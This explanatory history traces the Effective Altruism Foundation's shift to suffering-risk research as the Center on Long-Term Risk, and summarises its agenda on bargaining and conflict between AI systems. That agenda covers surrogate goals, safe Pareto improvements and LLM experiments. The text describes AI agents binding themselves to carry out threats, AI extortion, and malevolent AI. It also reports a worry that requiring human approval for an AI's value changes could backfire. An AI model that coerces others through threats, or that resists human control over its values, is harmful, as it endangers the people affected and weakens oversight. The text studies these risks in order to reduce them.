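# How the Effective Altruism Foundation Turned to Suffering Risks from AI and Became the Center on Long-Term Risk

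## What was the Effective Altruism Foundation, and what are s-risks?

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) was a Swiss and German charity that worked on many causes. At the start of 2017 it was campaigning for animals in Swiss ballots, raising money from professional poker players, supporting local groups across the German-speaking countries and paying a few researchers to think about the far future. Between 2018 and 2020 it gave up most of this work, moved from Berlin to London and renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). It was now a small research group that worked only on preventing advanced AI from causing suffering on an enormous scale.

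The charity was part of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out, using evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money and careers, and then to do it. They give everyone's interests equal weight, but they disagree a good deal about what this means they should do. Some fund health programmes in poor countries, some work on factory farming, and others subscribe to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists have mostly worried about existential risk (x-risk), the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Many expect the greatest danger to come from transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

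EAF's researchers shared most of this picture but started from different values. They favoured suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that prioritise reducing suffering over creating happiness. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) illustrates this with a thought experiment. A traveller with time for only one trip can fly to an empty planet and bring a million happy beings into existence, or fly to a planet where 1,000 beings live in misery and give them the means to live happily. Many people would go to the 1,000, and anyone who would has some sympathy with suffering-focused ethics. Holding such a view doesn't require thinking happiness is worthless, and most versions leave room for other values.

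In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, written at EAF's research project, the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), Sotala and Gloor (2017) defended the intuition that adding new people to the world is morally neutral. They also acknowledged the philosopher Hilary Greaves's finding that it is remarkably hard to formulate an acceptable theory that captures this intuition.

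### Two definitions of s-risk

Humanity or its successors could survive and fill space with suffering minds. On a suffering-focused view, that would be far worse than extinction. An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of an outcome like this. The exact definition has changed once, and the change is important.

Sotala and Gloor gave the older definition, in which an s-risk was a risk that the future would hold severe suffering in astronomical amounts, far more than Earth has seen in its whole history. For anyone who expects space colonisation and digital minds, that threshold is rather easy to reach. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that the energy of a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If 0.01% of those minds suffered, that would be 10²¹ suffering minds, roughly ten billion times the number of humans ever born.

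The figure of 0.01% comes from an exchange in the comments on the research agenda that EAF published in December 2019. One reader saw few plausible paths to an s-risk, because an AI indifferent to people could do without them and would have no particular reason to make them suffer. Another replied that this was probably wrong under the definition as written. An intergalactic civilisation that used 0.01% of its resources on simulations containing suffering (of wild nature, say, or in very realistic video games) would already qualify, even if everyone else lived well. The first reader then narrowed the claim to the biggest s-risks, where something is optimising for suffering on a wide scale. The two had been using the same word for catastrophes of very different sizes. A third reader was puzzled by a related case, in which people settle a great many planets and each ends up about as good and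 as bad as Earth is now. That would also be an s-risk, but the reader couldn't tell whether it should count as a disaster.

EAF was already reconsidering the wording and changed it soon after the agenda came out. It redefined s-risks as risks of events that bring about "suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means relative to expected future suffering. That expectation includes only suffering that someone's actions could affect, so finding far more suffering in parts of the universe nobody can reach would not make the rest insignificant.

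This definition compares suffering with what a person expects in the future, rather than with Earth's past. In the example of the 0.01% civilisation, someone might also give a 1% chance to a much worse future of the same size, in which a tenth of all resources go to running minds in agony. That possibility adds 0.1% of resources to the expected total, ten times what the simulations would use, so the simulations are a fairly small part of the suffering this person expects. Someone who thought the worse future impossible might expect nearly all suffering to come from the simulations, and would readily call them an s-risk. The new definition thus reserves the term for whatever seems most important to a person trying to reduce suffering. But it depends on forecasts nobody can check, and it gives no numerical threshold for "significant".

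Both definitions are still in use. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* (ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish), an entry on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, keeps the older one. CLR also put the new wording into some of its older texts, which can mislead anyone reading them for the history. For example, *S-risks* (Daniel, 2017), the written version of a conference talk that brought the term to a wider audience, now opens with the new definition and proposes the old one a few paragraphs later.

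Daniel introduced s-risks as the worst subclass of x-risks, but not every s-risk fits that description. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), a Center on Long-Term Risk essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, gives the example of a future with 10³⁵ happy beings in which some event creates 10²⁵ unhappy ones. Althaus and Gloor counted this as an s-risk, though it is not an x-risk in any serious sense, because humanity has hardly lost its potential.

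EAF named three ways an s-risk could come about: malevolence, accident and conflict. Malevolence means that someone very powerful wants others to suffer. Daniel thought this was a tiny part of what there was to worry about. As an example of an accident, he suggested that the first sentient AI systems might be unable to communicate in language, so people could make huge numbers of them suffer without noticing. Or an AI with some unrelated goal might run simulations of sentient creatures because it learned something useful that way. In a conflict, one side might threaten to cause suffering because the other side cares about preventing it, and then carry out the threat, even though neither wanted the suffering for its own sake. Conflict became the subject of the 2019 agenda.

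AI figures in all three because it might control a great deal for a long time. In *Our Mission*, posted on FRI's website before the change of name, Gloor argued that a superintelligent system could invent the technology for rapid space colonisation and would be very good at preserving its own goals. Anyone who influenced those goals might therefore affect the future for thousands or even millions of years.

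Daniel argued that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, since they require only technology that people worried about extinction were already discussing. This argument is somewhat hasty, because most of the scenarios above also depend on artificial minds that can suffer, and extinction caused by AI does not. He gave no probability for such minds, but noted that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow for them in principle.

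### From Basel to Berlin

EAF had two predecessors, both associations in Basel: GBS Switzerland, a local chapter of the Giordano Bruno Foundation, a German humanist organisation; and Effective Altruism Switzerland. They ran the same projects in parallel, partly because donations to Effective Altruism Switzerland became tax-deductible slightly earlier, so it received some large early gifts and hired some of the staff. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation's transparency page, GBS Switzerland transferred its activities and money to the new foundation in November 2015, and Effective Altruism Switzerland dissolved the following month. The foundation's charter gives it the broad aim of improving the lives of as many sentient beings as possible, and mentions poverty, animal suffering, international cooperation and future technologies.

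FRI is older than the foundation that ran it. On 11 July 2013 Brian Tomasik, a software engineer at Microsoft who had been posting essays on utilitarianism since 2006, started a Facebook poll to name a new organisation for research on future suffering, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. FRI began that month, and volunteers did all the work at first. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page lists FRI's 2013 expenses as zero. Tomasik left Microsoft that October to do research. EAF later wrote that it had founded the institute in 2013, counting its predecessors' history as its own.

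The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) opened its Berlin office in 2016. *Our plans for 2017* reported that EAF's staff had grown that year from the equivalent of 13 full-time employees to more than 25, and listed taking on too many projects among its mistakes. New management took over at the end of 2016 and largely agreed. *Annual Review 2017* put staff numbers at 18.5, with about half of the fall due to a project leaving. EAF had also stopped describing itself as a think tank. It now preferred "project incubator", meaning an organisation that starts and runs projects, and its projects in 2017 were varied.

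EAF's oldest line of work was building the effective altruism movement in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. It supported 32 local groups with guides, speakers and meetings for their leaders, gave career advice, and set up an introductory website in German. It also organised the movement's largest conference in continental Europe, which drew 350 people to Berlin in October 2017. In 2016 it launched a ballot initiative in Zurich to make the city spend more on development aid, and spend it more effectively.

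Raising for Effective Giving (REG), which started in 2014, asked professional poker players to give to charities that EAF considered effective. It had raised around €3 million by the end of 2017, according to EAF's plans for 2018. Most of the money came from a small number of high-stakes players. Two of REG's founders, Liv Boeree and Igor Kurganov, won a team event at the 2017 World Series of Poker and gave away half of the $273,964 prize. Some of the money already went to organizations working on risks from advanced AI. In 2017, the online poker site PokerStars donated about $230,000 to two of them, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Attempts to repeat the model in other industries, such as e-sports and finance, had little success.

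EAF also offered a less visible service, tax-deductible regranting. A donor in Germany, for example, could give to EAF, choose one of more than 30 organisations to receive the money, and deduct the gift from tax at home even if the recipient was in the United States. In 2017 EAF passed on more than a million dollars this way, about 90% of it to charities working on poverty. EAF guessed that the tax savings had led to something over $100,000 in donations that people would not otherwise have made, which is a better measure of the service's effect than the total.

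Sentience Politics wrote policy papers on animals and, like the Zurich initiative on aid, used Swiss direct democracy to put proposals before voters, such as basic rights for primates or a ban on factory farming. In November 2017, 60% of voters in Zurich approved a proposal to promote environmentally friendly food in the city. Some of EAF's pages date the project's start to 2013 and others to 2014. The earlier date must be right, because about a quarter of GBS Switzerland's spending in 2013 went to the project. Sentience Politics became independent in 2017, but EAF kept its research on wild animals as a separate project. The researchers used ecology, biology and economics to look for policies that would reduce wild animals' suffering, and they published five papers in their first six months.

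FRI's staff wrote about more remote questions than these, including population ethics, how quickly superintelligent AI might arrive, and decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. In one long article, Caspar Oesterheld considered whether people have reason to cooperate with similar reasoners in other universes whom they can never meet.

### S-risks before 2019

Concern about astronomical suffering was in the organisation from the start, and Tomasik had written about it even earlier. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, an essay he revised repeatedly after FRI's founding, Tomasik (2011) put the chance that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevented at about 70%. His main reason was that life on a planet captures a tiny fraction of its star's light, and a civilisation that harnessed much more of it could run vastly more minds. Unless suffering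 among those minds was extremely rare, total suffering would increase. The 70% is a personal estimate and doesn't take happiness into account. Tomasik expected people like him to fail if they tried to stop colonisation, and thought they would do better to offer its supporters an end to their opposition in return for stronger safeguards against suffering.

Althaus and Gloor's 2016 essay turned the worry into an argument about priorities. They compared reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets over all the futures that might follow, some wonderful and some terrible. Whether a person should want to reduce that risk depends on the ratio of happiness to suffering they expect in the future and on their exchange rate, the amount of happiness they think it takes to make up for one unit of suffering. Someone who expects ten times as much happiness as suffering but has an exchange rate of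 100 would conclude that reducing extinction risk does more harm than good.

The two authors granted that expected happiness probably exceeds expected suffering when the two are weighed equally. But they did not accept the ratio of a million to one that some prominent effective altruists had suggested to them in conversation, and they attributed it partly to wishful thinking. They also argued that avoiding the worst futures might be easier than achieving one of the very best, and that hardly anyone was trying to avoid them. They did not oppose work to prevent extinction and, like Tomasik, wanted to cooperate with the people doing it.

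In 2016 EAF's board gave FRI half of all unrestricted donations, more than any other project received. For 2017 FRI planned work on "suffering-focused AI safety", meaning ways to prevent the AI outcomes that would contain the most suffering. By December 2017 the idea had become a priority for EAF as a whole. In its plans for 2018, EAF described its vision as a world without extreme suffering and promised special attention to "steering the future away from dystopian outcomes (s-risks)".

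That applied outside the research team too. The community project planned to count how many people changed their career plans to reduce s-risks, including those who meant to earn money and fund the work. FRI's research questions for the coming year included how to keep superintelligent AIs from causing suffering when they come into conflict, alongside population ethics and the theory of rational choice.

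## What did EAF give up, keep and move?

EAF gave up its other projects over several years. Sentience Politics left in 2017, most of the community work in 2018 and wild-animal research in January 2019, while EAF kept collecting money for other charities until the end of 2021. In a fundraising appeal at the end of 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk gave what it described as a simplified history, in which it ran many projects besides s-risk research until 2019, and then "this stops".

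### Animals, local groups and Zurich

When Sentience Politics became independent, its research division also split off, according to the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). The division became the Sentience Institute, which studies how advocates can get people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings. EAF provided some of the institute's first funding. Sentience Politics later collected the 100,000 signatures needed for a national vote on banning factory farming in Switzerland. Much of the groundwork dated from its time at EAF.

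EAF had kept its wild-animal research but funded it only with donations earmarked for it, which probably made the project easier to give up. In January 2019 the project merged with another group, Utility Farm, to form the Wild Animal Initiative, and EAF was no longer responsible for it.

The community work was a bigger loss. In the plan for 2018 it still had three to four full-time posts and 28% of the budget. By December 2018, when it set out its plans for 2019, the Effective Altruism Foundation (2018) was transferring most of this work to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement internationally; LEAN, a network that helps local groups; and the local groups themselves. EAF later listed the handover in Germany among its mistakes. In August 2019 it realised that it had done too little to prepare for someone else to coordinate the community nationally, and it had to put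 more resources into this for the rest of the year. EAF kept the career advice for people who wanted to work on s-risks.

EAF saw the Zurich ballot initiative through to the end, although by the time of the vote it was already moving to London to focus on AI. In November 2019, 70% of voters accepted a counterproposal that raised the city's development aid from about $3 million to about $8 million a year, and the city committed to using research on effectiveness to decide how to spend it. EAF estimated that it had spent roughly $25,000 on the initiative and incurred another $190,000 in opportunity costs. It estimated the present value of the extra aid at $20 million to $160 million, depending on the assumptions, and even the low end of that range is about 90 times the combined cost.

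EAF's work on aid continued, at least formally, after the change of strategy. A grant record reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Effective Altruism Foundation* shows that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, recommended $697,268 for EAF in January 2022 to research aid policy in Europe. Open Philanthropy had also supported this work in October 2020.

### Poker players and tax receipts

REG was harder to give up, because it was raising a lot of money for very little work. By the end of 2017, EAF had concluded that more effort in the poker world no longer brought in more donations, and it planned to advise other rich donors instead. Staff spent about 100 hours on German philanthropists and another 100 on the blockchain community, then dropped both, according to the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Review of Fundraising Activities of EAF in 2018* (2019). REG and the regranting service still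 registered almost $10 million in donations in 2018. EAF estimated that about $5.5 million of this would not have been given otherwise. The two projects cost $171,263 to run. More than half the money came from one December campaign, the Double Up Drive, in which poker players matched other people's gifts.

EAF declined to expand REG, even though REG raised roughly $30 for every dollar it spent. EAF argued that REG was difficult to scale and that raising money for other charities did not directly serve EAF's main priorities. Only about a third of what REG raised in 2018 went to longtermist charities. EAF had also come to think its style of fundraising was unsuited to the recipients it now favoured, such as individual scholars and little-known research groups.

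In 2021 EAF stopped actively promoting REG but kept the website and some activities going, according to the *Standard form publication requirement* it filled in for 2022 under Dutch charity rules. By EAF's count, REG had by then advised more than 500 donors and raised over $14 million since 2014. It is unclear what happened to REG afterwards.

The case for handing over the regranting service looked stronger. EAF passed on about $2.5 million for donors in 2018, but many of them would have given anyway. To estimate how much of the money was extra, EAF treated the tax deduction as a discount and assumed that giving rises by the same percentage as its price falls. In its model, a donor who gave an amount A at a marginal tax rate t would have given A × √(1 − t) without the deduction. At the 33% rate that EAF used for Germany, someone who gave €100 would otherwise have given about €82. EAF estimated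 the extra giving across all donors at $385,609.

EAF then subtracted $102,758 in expenses and $225,000 for what its staff could have earned and given away in very well-paid jobs, which left a net benefit of just $57,851. It admitted it wasn't confident in the method, and the formula does seem wrong. EAF used the donor's total outlay as the price of a gift, but the usual measure is the cost of getting one more euro to the charity. With that measure and the same assumption about behaviour, the German donor would have given €67, the amount the gift cost after tax. The extra giving would then be nearly twice as large, and the net benefit several times larger. The service may well have been worth more than EAF believed, although this doesn't mean EAF was the right organisation to run it.

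Effektiv Spenden, a German donation platform that Sebastian Schwiecker launched in April 2019, took over EAF's regranting service. It had been in touch with EAF since 2018. According to *Effektiv Spenden takes over EAF’s donation regranting service* (2020), EAF stopped taking donations for other charities in Germany on 31 December 2020 and in Switzerland a year later. Since 2014 it had processed more than 28,000 donations, worth over €19 million, for almost 50 organisations.

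### Fewer people for the same money

EAF's yearly plans show how quickly it shrank. The last column divides the budget by the number of posts.

| Year | Planned budget | Full-time posts | Budget per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | CHF 953,679 | 14–19 | CHF 50,000–68,000 |
| 2019 | $925,000 | 12 | $77,000 |
| 2020 | $994,000 | 7.4 | $134,000 |

A Swiss franc was worth about a dollar, so the total budget hardly changed, but what it was spent on did. In the plan for 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation gave FRI 33% of the budget, more than any other project, and two-thirds went to community work, fundraising and wild animals. A year later, the foundation no longer broke the budget down by project. Donors also could no longer earmark gifts for REG or FRI, except perhaps very large ones, so someone who wanted to support the poker fundraising but not s-risk work now had to support both.

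Between 2019 and 2020 the budget per post rose by 74%. EAF attributed this to losing access to free office space and to the much higher cost of living in London than in Berlin. The number of staff also fell by a third, which may explain some of the increase, because the budget covers all of EAF's spending and costs such as accounting don't fall in proportion to staff.

EAF had planned to grow in one area in 2019, grantmaking. It wanted to hire a researcher to find people and organisations worth funding, and someone for operations. It made two job offers, but one candidate declined and the other left within months. Partly because of this, EAF's grant fund still held $600,000 at the end of the year.

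### London and a new name

EAF moved its headquarters from Berlin to Primrose Hill in London in late 2019. It expected to attract and keep staff more easily there, and it wanted to be near other researchers in London and Oxford. A report it published that year on what it called disruptive research groups had also made it notice that nobody was leading its research and that its researchers were too scattered. Six people were to work from the new office, and EAF expected some of the remote researchers to join them in 2020.

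EAF lacked a research leader and turned to Jesse Clifton, a doctoral student in statistics at North Carolina State University and the main author of EAF's research agenda on conflict between AI systems. It hired him part-time in 2019 and hoped he would become lead researcher in mid-2020, but he was already Research Director by March of that year.

The name changed on 6 March 2020, and the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) gave separate reasons for dropping each old name. "Foundational Research Institute" sounded grandiose for such a small group, and outsiders had said so. British law also restricts the use of the word "institute". And the name suggested an organisation that mainly wrote academic papers, when it also made grants, ran workshops and advised people on their careers.

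In Britain, people could easily confuse the name "Effective Altruism Foundation" with the Centre for Effective Altruism. EAF had also chosen the name's German equivalent to coordinate the German-speaking community, which it no longer did. The legal entities kept the name because changing that as well would have meant more work.

The team and its friends came up with over 600 ideas for a new name. They left out "suffering" because, in their experience, academics and others outside effective altruism took the word to mean direct charity or activism on present-day problems. They put it in the tagline and mission statement instead, and hoped that "risk" would convey the aim of preventing bad outcomes. They also wanted a name that would still fit if their strategy changed again. The one they chose is broad enough for that, but it would suit almost any group worried about the distant future, so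 a newcomer can't tell from it what CLR works on.

### EAF's mistakes and its four questions

EAF published a list of its mistakes every year, and the lists for 2018 and 2019 are mostly about the change of direction. In the 2018 list, it wrote that it had changed its strategy too slowly and done too little strategic planning, so staff had spent time on the wrong things. It also regretted not having published a research agenda yet. It published the agenda in December 2019, but in that month's list it was still unhappy with how little research it had put out. It had shared nine papers only with people who attended its workshops.

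EAF also admitted in 2019 that, when it decided to concentrate on s-risk research, it had not realised how much this would change everyone's daily work. It thought it could have made the transition easier for them. It also admitted that it had explained the move to London carelessly. Some of those who opposed the move got the impression that EAF hadn't thought it through, and EAF had to spend time explaining its reasons afterwards.

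To judge its future performance, EAF adopted four questions that it called deliberately vague, an idea it took from the charity evaluator GiveWell. The questions were whether it was building a research group with outsized influence, whether its work had led to research that helps reduce s-risks, whether the intended readers had engaged with that research, and whether the organisation was healthy. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) answered them at the end of 2020, using comments from its own team.

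EAF was most confident in its answer about building the group. It had hired six people for the research team and had grown to about ten full-time posts. Its first summer fellowship had drawn 67 applications, and all 11 people who received an offer accepted. The programme led directly to at least four hires and two grants. Only operations had shrunk, after the chief operating officer and an analyst left.

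CLR reported research progress on how bargaining between AI systems might fail and on the danger from malevolent people, though much of this work was internal. It did least to spread its work. The pandemic ruled out workshops, and the main effort was a series of talks at seven organisations, including OpenAI and Open Philanthropy. CLR described the year's successes as mostly capacity and internal progress, so the 2019 complaint about unpublished work still applied.

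As for its organizational health, CLR thought its people were in suitable roles. But it was still trying out a new director, and its reserves had fallen significantly despite a two-year, $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Such vague questions are easy to answer favorably, particularly for people judging their own work, and CLR planned to ask outside experts for their views the following year.

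### From 2020 to 2026

The director it needed to replace, Jonas Vollmer, had helped found the organisation in 2013 and had run EAF with Stefan Torges since 2018. Vollmer left in June 2020 to run Effective Altruism Funds, a grantmaking programme at the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to an older staff page of the Center on Long-Term Risk. He later co-founded and co-led Macroscopic Ventures, a nonprofit funder formerly called Polaris Ventures. Manifund's *Jonas Vollmer* shows him raising money for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*. Torges took on much of CLR's operations work in 2020. He too went to Macroscopic Ventures, as managing director, and oversaw more than $20 million in AI safety grants before joining the research organisation Forethought, according to Forethought's *Stefan Torges*.

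CLR became independent in stages. In 2021 a separate charity with the same name started in Britain, and in December EAF transferred part of its British research to it, according to EAF's *Standard form publication requirement* for that year. EAF kept the rest, so for a while both charities did research under the CLR name. In 2022 EAF still ran a summer fellowship for six junior researchers and awarded CHF 302,249 through the CLR Fund.

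Money ran short soon afterwards. At the end of 2022, citing only "recent events", CLR cut its planned 2023 budget by 30%, and staff took voluntary pay cuts. Even then it had only enough money for six months, whereas EAF had held enough for 15 months in late 2019. CLR was looking for at least $750,000, which would give it nine months of funding and time to apply for a large institutional grant.

Clifton, by then Executive Director, stepped down in January 2025 after becoming convinced that nobody can tell whether work meant to reduce s-risks makes expected suffering smaller or larger (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025). The other researchers on the conceptual team had reached a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. Clifton took a part-time job at Polaris Ventures, mainly to lead its grantmaking on animal welfare.

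Tristan Cook became Managing Director and Mia Taylor became Interim Research Director. Both had first come to CLR as summer fellows. Taylor left in August, and Niels Warncke took over the empirical research. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that departures had forced the center to cut back its community work, and sets a fundraising goal of $400,000 towards new hires and a year's reserves.

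The Center on Long-Term Risk says that EAF, the Swiss foundation, ceased operations in 2025. Effective Altruism Foundation's *EAF Germany* has a similar notice about the association in Berlin.

By November 2026 CLR had nine staff, including Cook, and had taken on eight summer fellows that year. CLR's *Team* page lists Clifton, Taylor and Torges among its six trustees. Macroscopic Ventures, where Vollmer, Torges and Clifton had worked, was one of CLR's funders.

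## Why did it choose conflict between AI systems, and has the choice lasted?

EAF chose to work on conflict between AI systems because it expected the worst suffering to come from someone with a reason to cause it, and a threat can give such a reason even to an agent that doesn't want anyone to suffer. CLR was still working on conflict in 2026, but by then most of its summer fellows were studying malice in AI models instead.

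### The case for working on conflict

In a later overview of its work, the Center on Long-Term Risk counted several "agential" s-risks, in which an agent causes suffering on purpose, among the largest in expectation.

EAF thought that threats against altruistic values, such as a concern to prevent suffering, might be among the largest sources of expected suffering. It cited the Cold War as a time when threats had endangered civilisation. An awkward consequence is that people with compassionate values become better targets for such threats as they gain power.

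Many threats are empty, however. Clifton (2020) gave the standard reason in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, the agenda that EAF began posting in December 2019. Once the target has refused, carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off and can no longer change the target's mind. A target who sees this will refuse. But an AI might be able to rewrite itself, or build a successor, so that the threat has to be carried out, and then let others inspect the code. The same abilities would make promises more believable, so it isn't obvious that AI makes conflict more likely on balance. Clifton also acknowledged that research on commitments could make threats more effective.

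The other two parts of CLR's case are about where a small group can help. CLR wrote that hardly anyone else was doing technical work to prevent AI failures that lead to great suffering, and that few people were working on conflict between AI systems that each faithfully serve their own side. It also argued that better bargaining between AI systems would help people with almost any values, since a war between these systems could kill everyone or waste much of what a civilisation could achieve. It conceded that the case was clearer for people who put suffering first.

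CLR gave the least support to the claim that such a conflict is likely enough to worry about. It listed ways intelligent agents could still end up fighting, such as bluffing about their strength or making commitments that clash, but it gave no probability. It said some very smart people disagreed, and assumed for the rest of the overview that the risk was high enough.

### What was in the agenda

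Clifton's six-part agenda is about what he called cooperation failure, which covers wars, coercion and other outcomes where the parties destroy something they could have kept.

The first, on strategy and governance, covers how power will be distributed when transformative AI arrives and which distributions are safest. It also covers commitment races, as in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Each driver has a reason to be the first to throw the steering wheel out of the window, but if both do it at once, they crash.

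The second part is about credibility, or when one agent has reason to believe another. Clifton was interested in games whose players submit computer programs that can read each other's code. Two selfish players would normally betray each other in a prisoner's dilemma played once. If they submit programs instead, both have a reason to choose one that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which lets them cooperate.

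The third is peaceful bargaining. Suppose two countries want a territory worth d to each. The first would win a war with probability p, and fighting would leave each country worse off by c. War is worth pd − c to the first country and (1 − p)d − c to the second. If they trust the same war simulator, they can use it to pick the winner with the same odds, and each avoids the loss of c. They still have to agree on p, and the loser has to honour the result.

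In the fourth part, Clifton proposed experiments with existing machine-learning systems, for example to test whether AI agents that train together pick up human habits such as punishing unfairness even when it leaves them worse off. The fifth part covers people who bargain with AI systems or oversee them, since people often don't act as game theory recommends. In the last and most philosophical part, Clifton asked how agents with limited computing power should make decisions, and whether an agent should cooperate because its choice is evidence of what similar agents will choose.

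### Surrogate goals

The third part also contains the agenda's most distinctive proposal, surrogate goals. A surrogate goal is a harmless extra goal that someone gives an agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the person cares about.

In an example with invented figures, a threatener demands 10 units of some resource and will otherwise destroy 100 units of what the target values. If the target gives in 80% of the time and the threatener always carries out a refused threat, the target's expected loss is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28.

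Now suppose the target hands its decisions to an AI agent that also wants a harmless button to stay unpressed, and cares about this as much as about the 100 units. The threatener can threaten to press the button instead. The agent still gives in 80% of the time, but when it refuses, the only result is that the button gets pressed. The target's expected loss falls to 0.8 × 10 = 8, while the threatener gets as much as before.

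For this to work, the threatener must find the button as good a target as the original one. The threatener must believe that the agent will react in the same way, and must not lose more by carrying out the new threat. In his example, Clifton made the threatener lose slightly less by carrying out the surrogate threat (1.9 instead of 2), so that a rational threatener would never prefer the original target.

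The benefit would also disappear if threats became much more common. With the figures above, this would happen if they became 3.5 times as frequent, since 3.5 × 8 = 28. Clifton saw a related danger if an agent protected its surrogate goal with a second surrogate, then a third. If each had to be a little more attractive to threaten than the last, the target could give up far more than it would with only one.

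A simpler defence would be to commit the agent never to give in, but the threatener would lose from this and may try to make a commitment first. A surrogate goal leaves the threatener no worse off, and the agent's designers don't need to work out who has the stronger bargaining position.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, including Clifton, tried this with language models in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026). In their example, a competitor threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless it leaves the local market. In the surrogate version, the competitor threatens to burn the $100 instead. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate, and checked whether a model responded to both the same way.

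Simply explaining the idea in the prompt worked much less well than training the model on the right responses or using three separate prompts. The first of these prompts detected a surrogate threat, the second translated it into an ordinary one, and the third asked for a response to the translation without mentioning surrogates. Training and the three prompts were about equally accurate, but the three prompts had fewer side effects on the model's other behaviour. The experiments measured only how the target responded. They did not test whether a threatener could be convinced, which may well be the harder problem.

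### Safe Pareto improvements

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work at the organisation in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post. In 2021, Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer published a more general theory of safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). An SPI is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, however the bargaining turns out. Surrogate goals and the simulated war can both be SPIs.

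*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example of what "safe" means here. Two players play Chicken with the payoffs in the middle column below.

| What the players do | Original payoffs | Payoffs after the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
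| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

An obvious compromise is to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 3 to each player on average. But a player who is confident of winning expects 5 and will refuse the toss. If both are confident, they can't agree and may crash.

The SPI avoids this argument because it doesn't settle who wins. Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, which makes a crash less bad but also shrinks the advantage of daring over swerving, so daring is worthwhile at the same odds as before. The players should therefore play as they would have anyway, and in every case neither is worse off than before and at least one is better off. The extra value comes from another outcome in the original game, which is worth 8 to the first player and nothing to the second. The second player would never choose it alone, but the players can commit to it and share the 8. If both dare, they reduce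 the loss by committing to a lottery between a real crash and both swerving.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld, who work at universities in Texas and Pittsburgh, show that if an outsider is willing to bet on the result, safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) exist for almost any game except those where one side's gain is always the other's loss.

It is less clear that every agent would want to use one. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé studied players who submit programs that can renegotiate when their original strategies would lead to conflict. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers to submit a program that renegotiates. CLR was still examining those assumptions in 2026.

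### Objections to the choice

When the agenda came out, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who ran the Alignment Newsletter, saw few plausible paths to an s-risk. He agreed that threats were the most plausible path and that the agenda dealt with neglected problems. He wrote that working on it made sense for anyone who thinks s-risks matter far more than extinction, but he expected that other people would do more good through other safety research. He thought an AI that is merely indifferent to people was a more likely failure and easier to prevent by technical means.

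Another reader replied that parts of the agenda are relevant to that failure too, because many plans for controlling AI keep a human involved, and it helps to know when people believe an AI's commitments. Shah still wouldn't have recommended those parts, because other work addressed the problem more directly. But he rewrote a paragraph that had made the agenda sound useful only for s-risks, and added that it might be quite important for strategy research.

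Another reader asked whether caring about s-risks leads to different technical goals at all, since the six headings hadn't given that impression. Clifton answered that it definitely changes which problems come first and draws attention to certain dangers, such as an attempt to give an AI human values that nearly succeeds but produces something terrible. He had deliberately chosen topics that would also be valuable to people with other priorities.

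That answer makes the agenda easier to support, but it weakens the argument from neglect, because other people may take up a problem that matters to everyone. Some people have taken this one up. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, had 44 authors, including researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and many universities. Clifton was one of the organisers and listed both the foundation and CLR as his affiliations. The report treats conflict, including extortion, as one of three main ways that groups of AI systems can fail, and it warns that aligning each AI with its own users won't prevent conflict if the users' interests differ.

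CLR gave several reasons for people to work on this now, even though later AI systems may be much better at it. Alignment might fail early, so that nobody ever has a trustworthy AI to ask. The first aligned systems would have to bargain over the design of their successors, and could get it wrong. Events might also move too fast.

By 2026 CLR had conceded part of the point. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published that April, DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default. He worries that people or early AI systems will make this impossible by mistake. Two AIs might each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource before either can check what the other has done. Or a developer might take the seemingly prudent step of forbidding its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed all the humans, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate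 goal.

DiGiovanni also worries that protection against conflict could make agents greedier, much as insurance can make people careless. An agent that would have demanded 50% might demand 60% once a failed negotiation does less harm. Others would then have a reason to refuse the SPI. He planned to test whether current models make commitments that rule out SPIs, to study when agents would agree to SPIs, and to prepare for AI systems to do some of the research.

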